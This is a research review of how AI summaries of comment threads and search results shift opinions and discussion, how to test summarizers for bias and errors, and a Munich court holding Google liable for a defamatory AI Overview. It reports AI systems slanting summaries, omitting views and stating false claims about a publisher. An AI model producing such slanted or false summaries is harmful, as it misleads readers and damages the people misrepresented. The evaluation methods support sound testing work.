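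Labeling a summary as machine-written doesn't seem to interfere with learning. Karell and colleagues told half of their participants who or what had written each text, and people who knew they were reading machine-written summaries remembered the facts just as well as people who didn't. The most useful evidence on opinions comes from Xu's search pages, where summaries headed "AI Overview" still moved attitudes by a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect might have been larger without the heading, since no group saw an unlabeled summary.

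Such a label is unlikely to help much, because readers can correct for a slant only if they know its direction and rough size, and the label shows only that software wrote the text. A reader who sees "AI Overview" above a summary about raw milk can't tell from the label that the summary leaves out the risks. A reader who discounts every labeled summary equally will also distrust the accurate ones.

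Many people still want summaries to be labeled. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants to imagine a summary that softened the language of distressing news without changing the facts. About a third would be comfortable relying on it only if it were clearly labeled, 29 percent would accept it without conditions, and a quarter wanted human oversight. Readers may reasonably want to know what they are reading even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade.

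### How long the effects last, and what happens in real use

No experiment described here checked a week later whether people's opinions had returned to where they started. Much of the effect may well fade, since the text took only a few minutes to read and the reader may never think about the subject again.

Repetition could work in the other direction. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell's view that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how much of each shift remains when the next summary arrives. Suppose every summary moves a reader by *d* in the same direction, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many summaries, the total approaches:

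total = d / (1 − r)

Shu and colleagues found a shift of 0.14 for default summaries. If half the shift survived each time, the total would be 0.28, which is still small. If nine-tenths survived, the total would be 1.4, a major change in someone's politics. The larger figure is not a realistic forecast, because summaries cover different subjects, don't all lean the same way, and probably have less effect on someone who has heard the argument before. But nobody has measured *r*, so the experiments can't rule out either a trivial long-term effect or a considerable one.

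Attention also differs between the experiments and real use. Xu's participants were paid to look at a fixed page and couldn't click on the results. Actual searchers can ignore the summary, open a page that contradicts it or search again. They also choose their own questions, often ones that suit what they already believe. Someone who types "benefits of raw milk" might well get a favorable summary, but probably liked raw milk already.

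Studies of actual products suggest smaller effects, though they measure behavior rather than beliefs. Weibo's summaries had no detectable effect on the tone of later posts, but few people may have opened them. On the car-selling website described earlier, leaving out a car's weaknesses raised appointment requests only slightly. Misleading summaries raised people's stated willingness to buy far more in the UC San Diego experiment.

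Car buyers have good reason to read beyond a summary. People have much less reason to do so when forming an opinion about a hashtag or a street closure, and no field experiment seems to have measured opinions on such topics.

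## Do summaries change how people discuss?

A summary above a thread can influence what people write below it. In experiments on simulated social media, summaries led to better comments but less participation, and the comments came to resemble the summary. On real shopping and video sites, some studies found that contributions became richer or more original, while others found that they became more alike.

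A summary can narrow a discussion even if it changes nobody's mind. A resident who supports closing the main street could write about the walk to school, the noise or the deliveries. If the summary mentions only the walk to school, more residents may write about that, and the council will learn less about the noise and the deliveries.

### Better comments, less participation

Heseltine and colleagues ran two online experiments on simulated social media, where participants could interact with the discussion. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that look good.

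Summaries raised the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative, but they also reduced engagement with the threads. The researchers describe this as a tradeoff between the quality and quantity of conversation.

Some of the improvement could come from a change in who commented. Suppose 100 people would each write one comment without a summary, with half the comments scoring 4 for quality and half scoring 2. The average is 3. If the summary satisfies 20 of the weaker writers and they don't comment, the average rises to 3.25, although nobody has written a better comment. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it only makes the groups comparable before people decide whether to comment.

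A forum's owner might welcome the higher average either way. But a town council that wants to hear from everyone would be worse off if it lost a fifth of the commenters, particularly if they wrote badly but knew something useful about deliveries.

The fixed reading time may explain why Govers and colleagues saw no such drop in willingness to join in. Their participants could not read the summary and leave, as a busy reader would.

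### Comments that resemble the summary

The comments in Heseltine's experiments also became closer in meaning to the summaries. The researchers suggest that a summary works as an anchor, a first piece of information that people stay close to when they form their response.

A comment can resemble a summary and still add to the discussion. Someone who reads that "opponents fear for local shops" might repeat the fear, or might reply that the shops on a nearby pedestrian street are doing well. A measure of similarity in meaning can't easily distinguish these comments, because both are about shops and trade and would probably score as similar to the summary.

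The risk is greater for subjects that the summary omits. Suppose a tenth of residents would bring up deliveries on their own, the summary doesn't mention them, and three in ten commenters take their subject from the summary. Deliveries then fall from 10 to 7 percent of new comments. If the platform updates its summary from nine randomly chosen comments, the chance that none of them mentions deliveries rises from 39 to 52 percent, so the first omission makes another more likely.

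This loop has a limit as long as some people ignore the summary. In the example, the share of comments about deliveries settles at 7 percent, because seven in ten commenters still choose their own subject. It would fall further only if more people relied on the summary, or if shopkeepers concluded that nobody was interested and stopped writing.

### Product reviews, richer or more alike

Shopping sites provide evidence from real use, much of it from natural experiments, in which researchers use a platform's introduction of summaries instead of assigning them at random. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* describes two such experiments whose results seem to conflict.

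Alavi and Nozari (2025), in *Algorithmic Summaries and Content Homogenization*, studied summaries of product reviews like those on Amazon and found that later reviews covered a narrower range of topics. Like Heseltine and colleagues, they attributed this to anchoring. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Sea of Reviews*, found that later reviews had richer content. They suggested that a summary shows reviewers that their reviews influence others, which encourages them to put more into the next one.

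Both results can be true at once. Without a summary, one hotel guest might write about breakfast, another about the elevator and a third about street noise. If they first read a summary that mentions breakfast and the elevator, all three might write about those two subjects. Each review would be richer because it covers two subjects instead of one, but together the reviews would cover two subjects instead of three. They would leave out street noise, the most useful subject for a traveler who sleeps badly.

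A third result is harder to reconcile with a loss of variety. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, studied two leading Chinese travel sites and found that summaries made reviewers try to stand out. When a site summarized only the text of reviews, later text-only reviews became more novel in meaning, and a larger share of reviews included pictures. When a site summarized both text and images, a smaller share of reviews included pictures, but those pictures were more novel.

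Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a wish to be unique. Few guests want to praise the breakfast after reading in a summary that hundreds of others already have. This wish would make people less likely to repeat what is in a summary, whereas anchoring would make them more likely to.

Which tendency is stronger may depend on the setting. Someone reviewing a week's vacation has plenty to say and perhaps takes some pride in the review, while someone reviewing a phone charger may welcome a hint about what to write. The finding could also depend on what a study measures. If a hotel's summary covers breakfast and the elevator, and every later guest writes about the pool instead, each review differs from the summary, but the reviews resemble one another. A study that measures distance from earlier content would report more novelty, while one that counts topics among the new reviews would report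 less variety.

All three studies are natural experiments, so other changes during the same period could also have affected their results. A platform may change other features when it introduces summaries, and reviewers may start using AI to write their reviews, which could make the reviews sound alike even if the summaries had no effect. A comparison group corrects for this only if the same changes affected it equally.

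### Video sites and the meaning of engagement

Studies of video sites conflict even on whether summaries increase or reduce participation. According to *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Less is More?* that summaries increased engagement, especially for long or practical videos. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Summaries on Creators and Viewers of Video-Sharing Platforms*, found fewer comments and upvotes.

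Video summaries describe the video, unlike summaries above a comment thread, which describe the discussion. They can help a viewer understand a difficult lecture well enough to comment on it, or they can reveal so much that the viewer doesn't watch. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* distinguishes summaries that recap the facts from teasers that leave out key details to make people curious. A viewer might read a recap of a ten-minute repair guide instead of watching it, but would still need the video after reading a teaser. Two platforms with different styles of summary, or different kinds of video, could therefore see opposite effects.

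A rise in total engagement can also hide a fall in one kind of engagement. *The multi-dimensional impact of AI-generated summaries on user behavior* (2026) reports a field experiment on a large Chinese video platform in which summaries increased both endorsements, such as likes, and commenting. But people wrote fewer top-level comments and more replies. If a video went from 60 top-level comments and 40 replies to 50 and 60, its total would rise by 10 percent while the number of new conversations fell by a sixth. The shift could mean that people talked to one another more, or that fewer of them raised a subject of their own.

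Results can also depend on whether researchers count comments or measure the share of viewers who comment. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 20 of them comment. If a summary persuades 200 barely interested people not to watch, only one of whom would have commented, the number of comments falls from 20 to 19, but the share of viewers who comment rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. Researchers could correctly report either that the summary reduced participation or that it increased it.

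The video research agrees better with the laboratory findings on how similar comments are. Pan, Wang and Li (2026) studied Bilibili, a Chinese site where viewers' comments float across the picture at the moment they refer to, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries*. The summaries there follow the video's timeline. By comparing segments of videos, they separated the effect of summaries from that of exciting moments, which attract comments anyway. Summaries increased the number of comments and made them more alike.

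Pan and colleagues link the similarity partly to anchoring and partly to viewers saving mental effort. Comments that float past during a video are short and quick to write, so people may copy a nearby phrase more readily than they would in a political argument. But the result shows that a summary on a real platform can make contributions more uniform without reducing their number.

### How a small bias could spread through a network

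If summaries influence what people write, others will read that writing and may respond to it. No experiment has followed this process across a whole social network, but a mathematical model shows the conditions under which a slight bias could grow.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, built such a model for AI tools that stand between users. They represent each person's opinion on a topic as a number *x* between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). A tool turns it into *f*(*x*), the opinion that others see. Each person then combines their own starting opinion with the opinions they see:

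x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = λ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>(0) + (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>) × Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> f(x<sub>j</sub>(t))

Here x<sub>i</sub>(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and W<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention that i gives to person j. Stubbornness, λ<sub>i</sub>, is the weight that i keeps giving to their starting opinion. Without a tool, f(x) = x, and the model is a standard one by Friedkin and Johnsen, which experiments with people support.

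In the simplest version, the tool pulls every opinion part of the way toward a fixed point ν, which it treats as neutral:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The pull is weaker when m is close to 1, and there is none for anyone whose opinion is already at the neutral point ν. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on the person's opinion. For example, a tool with a neutral point of 0.8 makes a lukewarm supporter sound more enthusiastic and a fanatical one less so.

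Suppose residents' opinions on the street closure average 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. Edited posts then average 0.53, a one-off bias of 0.03. If stubbornness is 0.3, reading those posts moves readers' average opinion to 0.521. The tool also shifts the posts they write next, and after this second round the average opinion is 0.534. It eventually settles at 0.557, almost twice as far from 0.5 as the first edited posts were.

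If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the final shift in the average is:

shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The table applies this to the same example with different levels of stubbornness.

| Weight on one's starting opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.527 |
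| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.642 |

So whether the network increases or reduces the bias depends mainly on how firmly people hold to their first opinion. When the bias is weak, the threshold for that firmness is close to one-half.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They let only some users adopt the tool and estimated *f* from edits made by Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the extreme case, with 60 percent of users adopting the tool, the average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple version, the multiplier would be that high only if people gave their starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less, however weak the bias.

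### Does the model apply to summaries?

The data behind *f* come from edited posts, not summaries. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning, much as a LinkedIn tool did for more than two years. Software then scored the opinion in each text. Gemma's edits made posts more favorable toward every topic except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns.

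An edited post replaces one person's words, while a summary condenses many people's words and usually leaves the originals a click away. In the simple model, this means readers give the summary only part of their attention. If residents gave it 5 percent of the attention they give to others, and read unaltered comments the rest of the time, the final shift in the example with a stubbornness of 0.3 would shrink from 0.057 to about 0.003. If they read only the summary, the shift would be the full 0.057.

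The result also depends on the bias keeping the same direction in every round and on readers accepting what they see. In the model, nobody discounts a post that sounds machine-written, reacts against a view they dislike, or leaves the site. People with firm opinions on abortion do all three. The assumptions seem more plausible for a new local issue, on which people have weak opinions and learn most of what they know from one another.

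The researchers also examined a feature closer to a summary, "Explain this post" on X, which uses Grok to give readers background on a post. They ran the feature's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, then used a language model to assess the 1,170 statements Grok produced. Grok's statements supported the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them (95 percent interval 9 to 38).

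Most of that difference came from one line in X's instructions, which called for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The test used Grok through X's developer tools and a small set of old posts, so the exact figure may not apply to the app. But it shows that a company can change the direction of *f* by changing one sentence in its instructions, without retraining the model. The test did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion or later posts.

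### Why laboratory effects might not appear on a real platform

Liu and Zhang found that summaries on Weibo had no detectable effect on the tone of later posts. They measured only sentiment, so the summaries could have narrowed the discussion without the study detecting it. Their result therefore doesn't show that the laboratory findings fail to carry over. Heseltine and colleagues found changes in the quality of comments, in participation and in similarity to the summary, but they too found no systematic rise in negative feeling.

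Their data can't show whether summaries affect participation. Hashtags with summaries had about 271 posts each and those without had about 146, but users had to request summaries, so already busy discussions were more likely to get one.

Some of the null result is probably due to Weibo users not seeing the summaries, which were folded, easy to miss, and at first available only in the mobile app. Participants in an experiment see what the researchers show them. Amazon puts its summaries at the top of the reviews, and Bilibili's follow the video as it plays, so effects on those sites are easier to understand.

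People also visit shopping sites and social media for different reasons. Liu and Zhang suggest that shoppers want to decide quickly and are happy to read a summary instead of the reviews, whereas people on social media often want to read the posts themselves, enjoy the company and the jokes, and pass the time. Friends and influencers also compete with the summary for their attention. Even people who read the summary may mainly notice the parts that fit what they already believe. If this is right, summaries will influence people less in a lively forum than in a product listing, however prominently a platform displays them.

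A simulated site can't reproduce most of this. Some people comment under a local news story every day and will keep doing so whatever appears at the top of the page. Others comment once a year, when something affects their own street, and a summary that seems to cover everything could easily put them off. The experiments can't show the net effect across these two groups on a particular platform.

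Similarity to the summary is the effect most likely to carry over, since it appeared in Heseltine's experiments and, in a related form, on Bilibili. Researchers could test for it on Weibo with the posts they already have, by using a model to write a summary for each hashtag that lacked one. Later posts would resemble these summaries to some extent even though no user saw them, because both concern the same event. The researchers would need to find a closer resemblance under hashtags where users could read the summary to suggest that people were following it. They would also have to compare hashtags that were equally busy beforehand.

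## How should a summarizer be tested?

A good test would sample real threads, compare each summary with its thread, and then change one thing at a time to see whether the summary changes when it shouldn't. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, often on news articles or survey answers. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines them for a deployed summarizer of public discussion, so the full plan is still a proposal.

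| Step | What it can reveal | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Draw real threads by topic, length and degree of conflict | Which discussions produce the most errors | Partial: tests have compared topics and lengths |
| Check claims and speakers | False statements and misattribution | Yes, for articles, two-person conversations and parliamentary debates |
| Measure coverage by opinion group | Whose views disappear | Yes, for reviews, tweets and survey answers |
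| Compare tone | Summaries warmer or harsher than the thread | Yes, for Weibo posts, reviews and interviews |
| Shuffle the comments and rerun | Position bias | Yes, for articles, tweets and survey answers |
| Swap a speaker's identity or side and rerun | Unequal treatment of people or opinions | Identity: yes, for news stories. Side: proposal |
| Ask the people in the thread | Whether they feel fairly represented | Partial |
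| Repeat after every model update | Whether an update made something worse | Partial: a few repeats, for news assistants and search summaries |

### Which threads, and how many?

Some discussions are harder to summarize than others. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 11 of 18 models did better on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, and scores were higher on topics where people had similar opinions. A tester should therefore list all the threads that had a summary in a given period, group them by topic, length and how much the participants disagreed, and pick threads at random from each group. The tester also needs a copy of each thread as it was when the system summarized it, since later comments and deletions could make a correct summary look wrong.

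The number of summaries to check depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

The number of summaries to check is n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m², where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To estimate a rate near 2 percent to within one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 750 summaries. Halving the margin would take about 3,000.

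A summarizer can still make errors even if a test finds none. If one summary in a hundred were wrong, a tester who checked 300 would still find no errors about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is 0.049. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n summaries is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3/n.

If a product writes a million summaries a day, an error rate of 2 percent means 20,000 wrong summaries a day. With a margin of error of one percentage point, the real number could be from 10,000 to 30,000. If a tester checks 300 summaries and finds no errors, there could still be 10,000 wrong summaries a day. To show that the number is below 100, the tester would have to check 30,000 summaries and find no errors.

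An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of thread. Suppose 5 percent of threads are heated, and the summarizer gets 11.5 percent of those wrong but only 1.5 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 2 percent. A random sample of 750 threads would include only about 38 heated ones, with perhaps four wrong summaries among them, which is too few for a reliable separate estimate. To get one, a tester has to sample extra heated threads, then give them a weight of only 5 percent when calculating the overall rate.

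### Comparing the summary with the thread

Checking a summary claim by claim means finding the comment behind each claim, which is slow in a thread of a thousand comments. In *Where did you get that?*, Violet B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) had software suggest source passages for each summary sentence and asked people whether the passages supported it. The summaries were GPT-3.5 paraphrases of sentences that another program had copied from the source. The suggested passages fully supported at least 74 percent of the sentences for news and reports on cyberattacks, but 59 percent for a collection of social media posts and news snippets about disasters, which is more like a public discussion.

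Some of the support that seemed to be missing was probably in the thread, but the software hadn't found it. A checker should search the thread before marking a claim as unsupported. The models in this test date from 2023, and newer software may search better.

Attribution needs a separate check because a summary can report all the opinions correctly but credit them to the wrong people. Cunningham and colleagues used a model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution to parliamentary debates from the summary alone. The same method would suit online threads when the summary names people. It doesn't depend heavily on the choice of model, since the scores from any two of the four they tried had a correlation of at least 0.74.

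Coverage depends on how the tester defines the opinion groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people who considered themselves a minority and the people whose opinions software picked out as unusual overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person used AI to help ferment kombucha, an unusual use, but did not report holding a minority view. Summaries underrepresented both groups, so a test that used only one definition would miss most of the people who fit the other.

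To test tone, the tester needs to compare the automated summary with a neutral summary of the same thread written by a person, because summaries and posts differ in style. The Weibo study did not have a human summary of this kind.

### What the EBU toolkit adds

A summary can also fail in ways other than its claims, coverage and tone. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and EBU published with their study of news assistants, lists 38 types of failure with examples. Its four criteria for a good answer (accuracy, context, distinguishing opinion from fact, and sourcing) largely match what journalists graded in that study, but the toolkit goes into more detail.

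An accurate summary gets the scope of a claim right and attributes statements to the right person. ChatGPT reported only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when that was the number for the UK alone, and it attributed a Ukrainian minister's remark to President Zelensky. Context includes viewpoints as well as facts, so Copilot failed on context when it gave only one side of a radio debate described in its source article.

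Copilot also confused opinion with fact when it treated the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as established, although several economists had rejected that account. Sources must be current and easy to open, but Copilot cited a page from 2006 when it said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. There are also operational faults, such as an overconfident tone, replies in the wrong language and answers that change with the wording of the question.

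These criteria need some adjustment for comment threads. Nearly everything in a thread is an opinion or an unverified claim, so attribution matters even more than in news, and a suitable way to cite sources is to link to the comments themselves. The toolkit warns against implying a false balance or consensus but provides no way to measure either, and coverage measures can help with this. It also sets no passing mark, so a company could truthfully report that it had "used the EBU criteria" and still release a summarizer that often failed them.

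### Shuffling the comments

A shuffle test gives the model the same comments in a different order. If the summaries differ consistently, the order must be responsible, because nothing else has changed. Ma could try every order because three articles can be arranged in only six ways. Ten comments can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, so a test on threads has to use a random sample of them. In Ma's test, it mattered which article came first, but it made no clear difference whether an article came second or third.

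The test also has to allow for the model's randomness, since many models write a different summary from the same input each time. The tester should first run the original order several times. Suppose the idea of closing the street only on weekends appears in 12 of 20 summaries with the original order, and in 19 of 20 when the weekend comments come first. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty. If the idea had appeared in 14 of the second set, the tester would have learned very little.

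Counting which opinions appear in a summary is probably better than relying on a general score. Ma thinks that test's measure of factual consistency can't detect a subtle preference for one article.

Threads are harder to shuffle than sets of articles because replies depend on the comments they answer. If a shuffle separates Joan's reply about trucks from Tom's question, the model may misread the reply for reasons unrelated to position bias. It is safer to move whole branches, keeping each reply with the comment it answers. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the debates in their real order and comparing early speakers with late ones, but a difference between them could also arise because opening speakers say different kinds of things.

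### Swapping the speakers

A swap test changes who is speaking and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and Tan's *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) is an early example. They took 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, and replaced the name with that of another president. The three abstractive models they tested named Trump less often than whoever replaced him.

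With so many articles, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and the paper mostly gives the direction of the differences, not their size. Models also associate famous people with their past. Most of the models tested linked Biden with the title "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president, and the abstractive models had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015. An article in which Trump does something Biden did may also conflict with facts a model learned in training. AI Forensics avoided the problems with famous names in its audit of Apple's model by using invented characters and changing their ethnicity.

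In a thread, a tester could change "as a shopkeeper" to "as a parent" or give a commenter a different name. Not every resulting change in the summary would be a fault. A shopkeeper worried about deliveries has firsthand knowledge, and a summary might reasonably give that worry more weight. Zhou and Tan leave open what an ideal summarizer should do with their paired articles, so the tester has to decide in advance which differences count as bias.

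Swapping sides is harder, and nobody seems to have published such a test for comment threads. For the street closure, the tester would rewrite the comments so that 60 people oppose the plan and 30 support it, instead of the reverse. If the model summarized the original thread as "most residents welcome the plan" and the rewritten one as "residents are divided", it would be treating the two sides unequally. Opposing arguments of equal strength are hard to write, so a test should use many threads and more than one writer.

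A tester can learn which way a bias runs only from threads where the two versions give different results. Suppose a tester swaps a commenter's identity in 300 threads, and in 270 of them the commenter's point appears in both summaries or in neither. In the other 30, the point appears only under the first identity 21 times and only under the second 9 times. Thirty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4 percent of the time. This is some evidence of bias, but a tester who tried ten different swaps should expect an occasional result like it by chance.

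### Asking the people in the thread

Pete would know at once that the summary had presented his sarcasm as support. A platform could show commenters the summary and ask whether it includes their view, whether the wording is fair and whether anything important is missing. The platform should ask about their view rather than their comment, because a three-sentence summary can't include a thousand comments.

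Two studies are partial precedents. Members of groups that used the Habermas Machine rated statements it had generated from their own opinions. The raters in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* saw summaries of other people's opinions, so they could judge whether somebody had expressed a view like theirs, but not whether the model had misread them.

People who feel ignored may not answer, or may have left the site, so the tester should compare response rates across opinion groups before trusting the average. Participants also need the original comments beside the summary. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), forum readers who tried AI summaries wanted to check them against the raw text, and one worried that the AI might have removed useful information. The readers were more willing to accept a summary that didn't replace the original.

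### When software does the grading

Most companies will want an LLM judge to do at least part of this work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a rate measured by an imperfect judge. Written for errors, their formula is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, a judge with FaithJudge's accuracy flagged 16.7 percent of summaries when only 5 percent were unfaithful. It caught 81.3 percent of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 13.3 percent of faithful ones, so the formula gives (16.7 − 13.3) / (81.3 − 13.3), which is 5 percent.

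The correction works only if the tester knows the judge's two rates, and measuring them requires summaries that people have also checked. When errors are rare, this can take more human checking than using no judge at all. By Lee's variance formula, estimating a 2 percent error rate to within one point with this judge would require people to check about 9,200 faithful summaries just to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. Without a judge, they could estimate the error rate equally well by checking 750 summaries. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1 percent of faithful summaries, people would need to check fewer than 600 faithful summaries to measure its false-alarm rate.

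The two rates can also differ between summarizers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against measuring them on one model and applying them to another without justification. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

Asking an LLM judge which of two summaries is better brings other problems. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to choose one, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53 percent for the least consistent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. The summaries in some pairs may have been almost equally good, so a tester should allow ties and run every comparison in both orders. *Blind to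 the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, even when a different model wrote them. People should therefore do the grading when machine summaries are compared with a human editor's.

A checklist can easily go wrong, although it seems to avoid such preferences by asking the judge only specific yes-or-no questions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (October 2026) started with 11 checks for summaries of chats and meetings, which a model had revised after seeing how people labeled 46 examples. A summary had to pass every check. On 100 new summaries, the checklist passed 40 of the 51 that people considered sound, or 78.4 percent.

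They then asked a model to review the checklist for ambiguity and gaps. After one round of rewording, the same judge passed only 28 of the 51 sound summaries, down from 40, because the reviewing model had tightened lenient wording derived from the human labels. After a second round, the judge passed 30 sound summaries and caught 42 of the 49 flawed ones, up from 40 before the review.

For a summarizer with a true error rate of 2 percent, that first round would raise the reported failure rate from about 23 to about 46 percent, even though the summaries were the same. A company could also lower its reported failure rate by loosening a few phrases, and an outsider who saw only that rate would not know.

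Every added check is another chance to fail a good summary. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5 percent of good summaries, and their errors are independent, only about 60 percent of good summaries will pass all ten. Under the same assumption, a checklist of all 38 of the EBU's failure types would fail about a third of good answers, even if each check wrongly failed only 1 percent of them.

Changing the judge made much less difference than changing the checklist, at least among the three Claude models in the study. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of sound outputs passed and the share of flawed ones caught, because overall accuracy can be misleading. One of their checklists, for security reports, passed only 5.6 percent of correct reports, yet would score 89 percent accuracy on a test set in which 90 percent of the reports were flawed. They also advise against letting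 a model add or tighten checks unattended. Anyone who publishes a summarizer's score should also publish the checklist used to produce it.

### Testing again after an update

An update can improve one quality and damage another. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the startup Oumi tested Google's search summaries for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from a benchmark of difficult factual questions. It ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85 to 91 percent. But the linked pages did not fully support 37 percent of the correct answers in the first test and 56 percent in the second. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 to 40 percent.

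Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers. The difference from real searches matters most for the large estimates that followed. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reported an estimate of 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year, which applies an error rate from deliberately difficult questions to ordinary searches, most of which are probably easier. The comparison between the two versions is more trustworthy because both were tested on the same kind of questions.

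Detecting a change in the error rate takes more summaries than measuring the rate once. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent, a tester would need about 3,800 summaries from each version, or about 1,100 for a rise from 2 to 4 percent. Using the same threads for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat. A company should keep some threads secret so that developers can't tune the new model to them, and add new ones for each test.

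### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can collect summaries and the visible comments without a platform's help, then check the summaries' claims, speakers and tone against those comments. They can also ask the same question repeatedly, as Goyal and colleagues did with Reddit Answers. This is enough to prove that a summary is false or leaves out an opinion.

Testing by outsiders usually can't explain why a summary leaves something out. If the shopkeepers are missing, the system may never have sampled their comments, or the model may have read them and left them out. Liu and Zhang could separate these two stages on Weibo only because they knew which posts each summary had used. Outsiders also can't see comments that a platform has removed, and they don't know how many summaries it has shown or to how many people.

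To run shuffle and swap tests, researchers must be able to give the summarizer new input. AI Forensics could do this because, according to The Decoder, Apple offers its model to app developers through a standard interface. Without such access, researchers could post invented threads on the platform, but real users might take them seriously. They could also test a public model that resembles the platform's, though the results might not apply to the platform's own summarizer.

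To make the whole plan possible, a platform would have to release the following for a random sample of its summaries:

- the text of the summary, with the model version and instructions that produced it
- the sampled posts, in the order the model received them, and the full set from which the system chose
- the number of people who saw the summary, and any complaints or corrections
- a test interface that runs the same system on threads supplied by researchers

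These are proposals, and the second raises a privacy problem because some of the posts may come from people who have since deleted them. Researchers could examine those posts on the platform's own computers without taking copies. They should also choose the sample themselves, or at least be able to verify that it is random, because a company could otherwise release only its best summaries. The amount of data is small, since 750 summaries are less than 0.1% of a day's output for a service that writes a million a day.

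## What rules and norms should govern summarizers, and who answers for errors?

In May 2026, a court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. Four days later, a court in Berlin treated these summaries as a new way of presenting search results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't seem to have decided between the two views yet. The newest UK and EU measures on summaries concern Google's search pages, so they barely apply to summaries of comments.

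Courts can also deal with only some of the errors summarizers make. A company falsely accused of fraud in a summary can ask for an injunction, but a commenter whose idea was left out would probably have no legal claim. Protection against omissions depends mostly on what platforms choose to do.

### The Munich case

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when people typed the name of a Munich publishing house. Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described how the company supposedly tricked customers into subscriptions, listed the warning signs and gave advice on what to do. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source cited in the overview was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

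The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The two companies asked the Munich Regional Court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that doesn't require a full trial. In its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), the court granted most of their request. If Google repeats the claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time.

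As Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, German courts have long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list, so a search engine has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly responsible for the harm, mainly because the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court also considered the overview Google's own statement because it answered the query in its own words and under its own headings.

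Google relied on earlier rulings that had spared search engines a general duty to check. The courts in those cases reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't investigate claims by strangers. The Munich court replied that people can search well without AI Overviews, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the law firm had written nothing about them.

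Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a headline that makes sense by itself can make the newspaper liable even if the article inside would correct the false impression.

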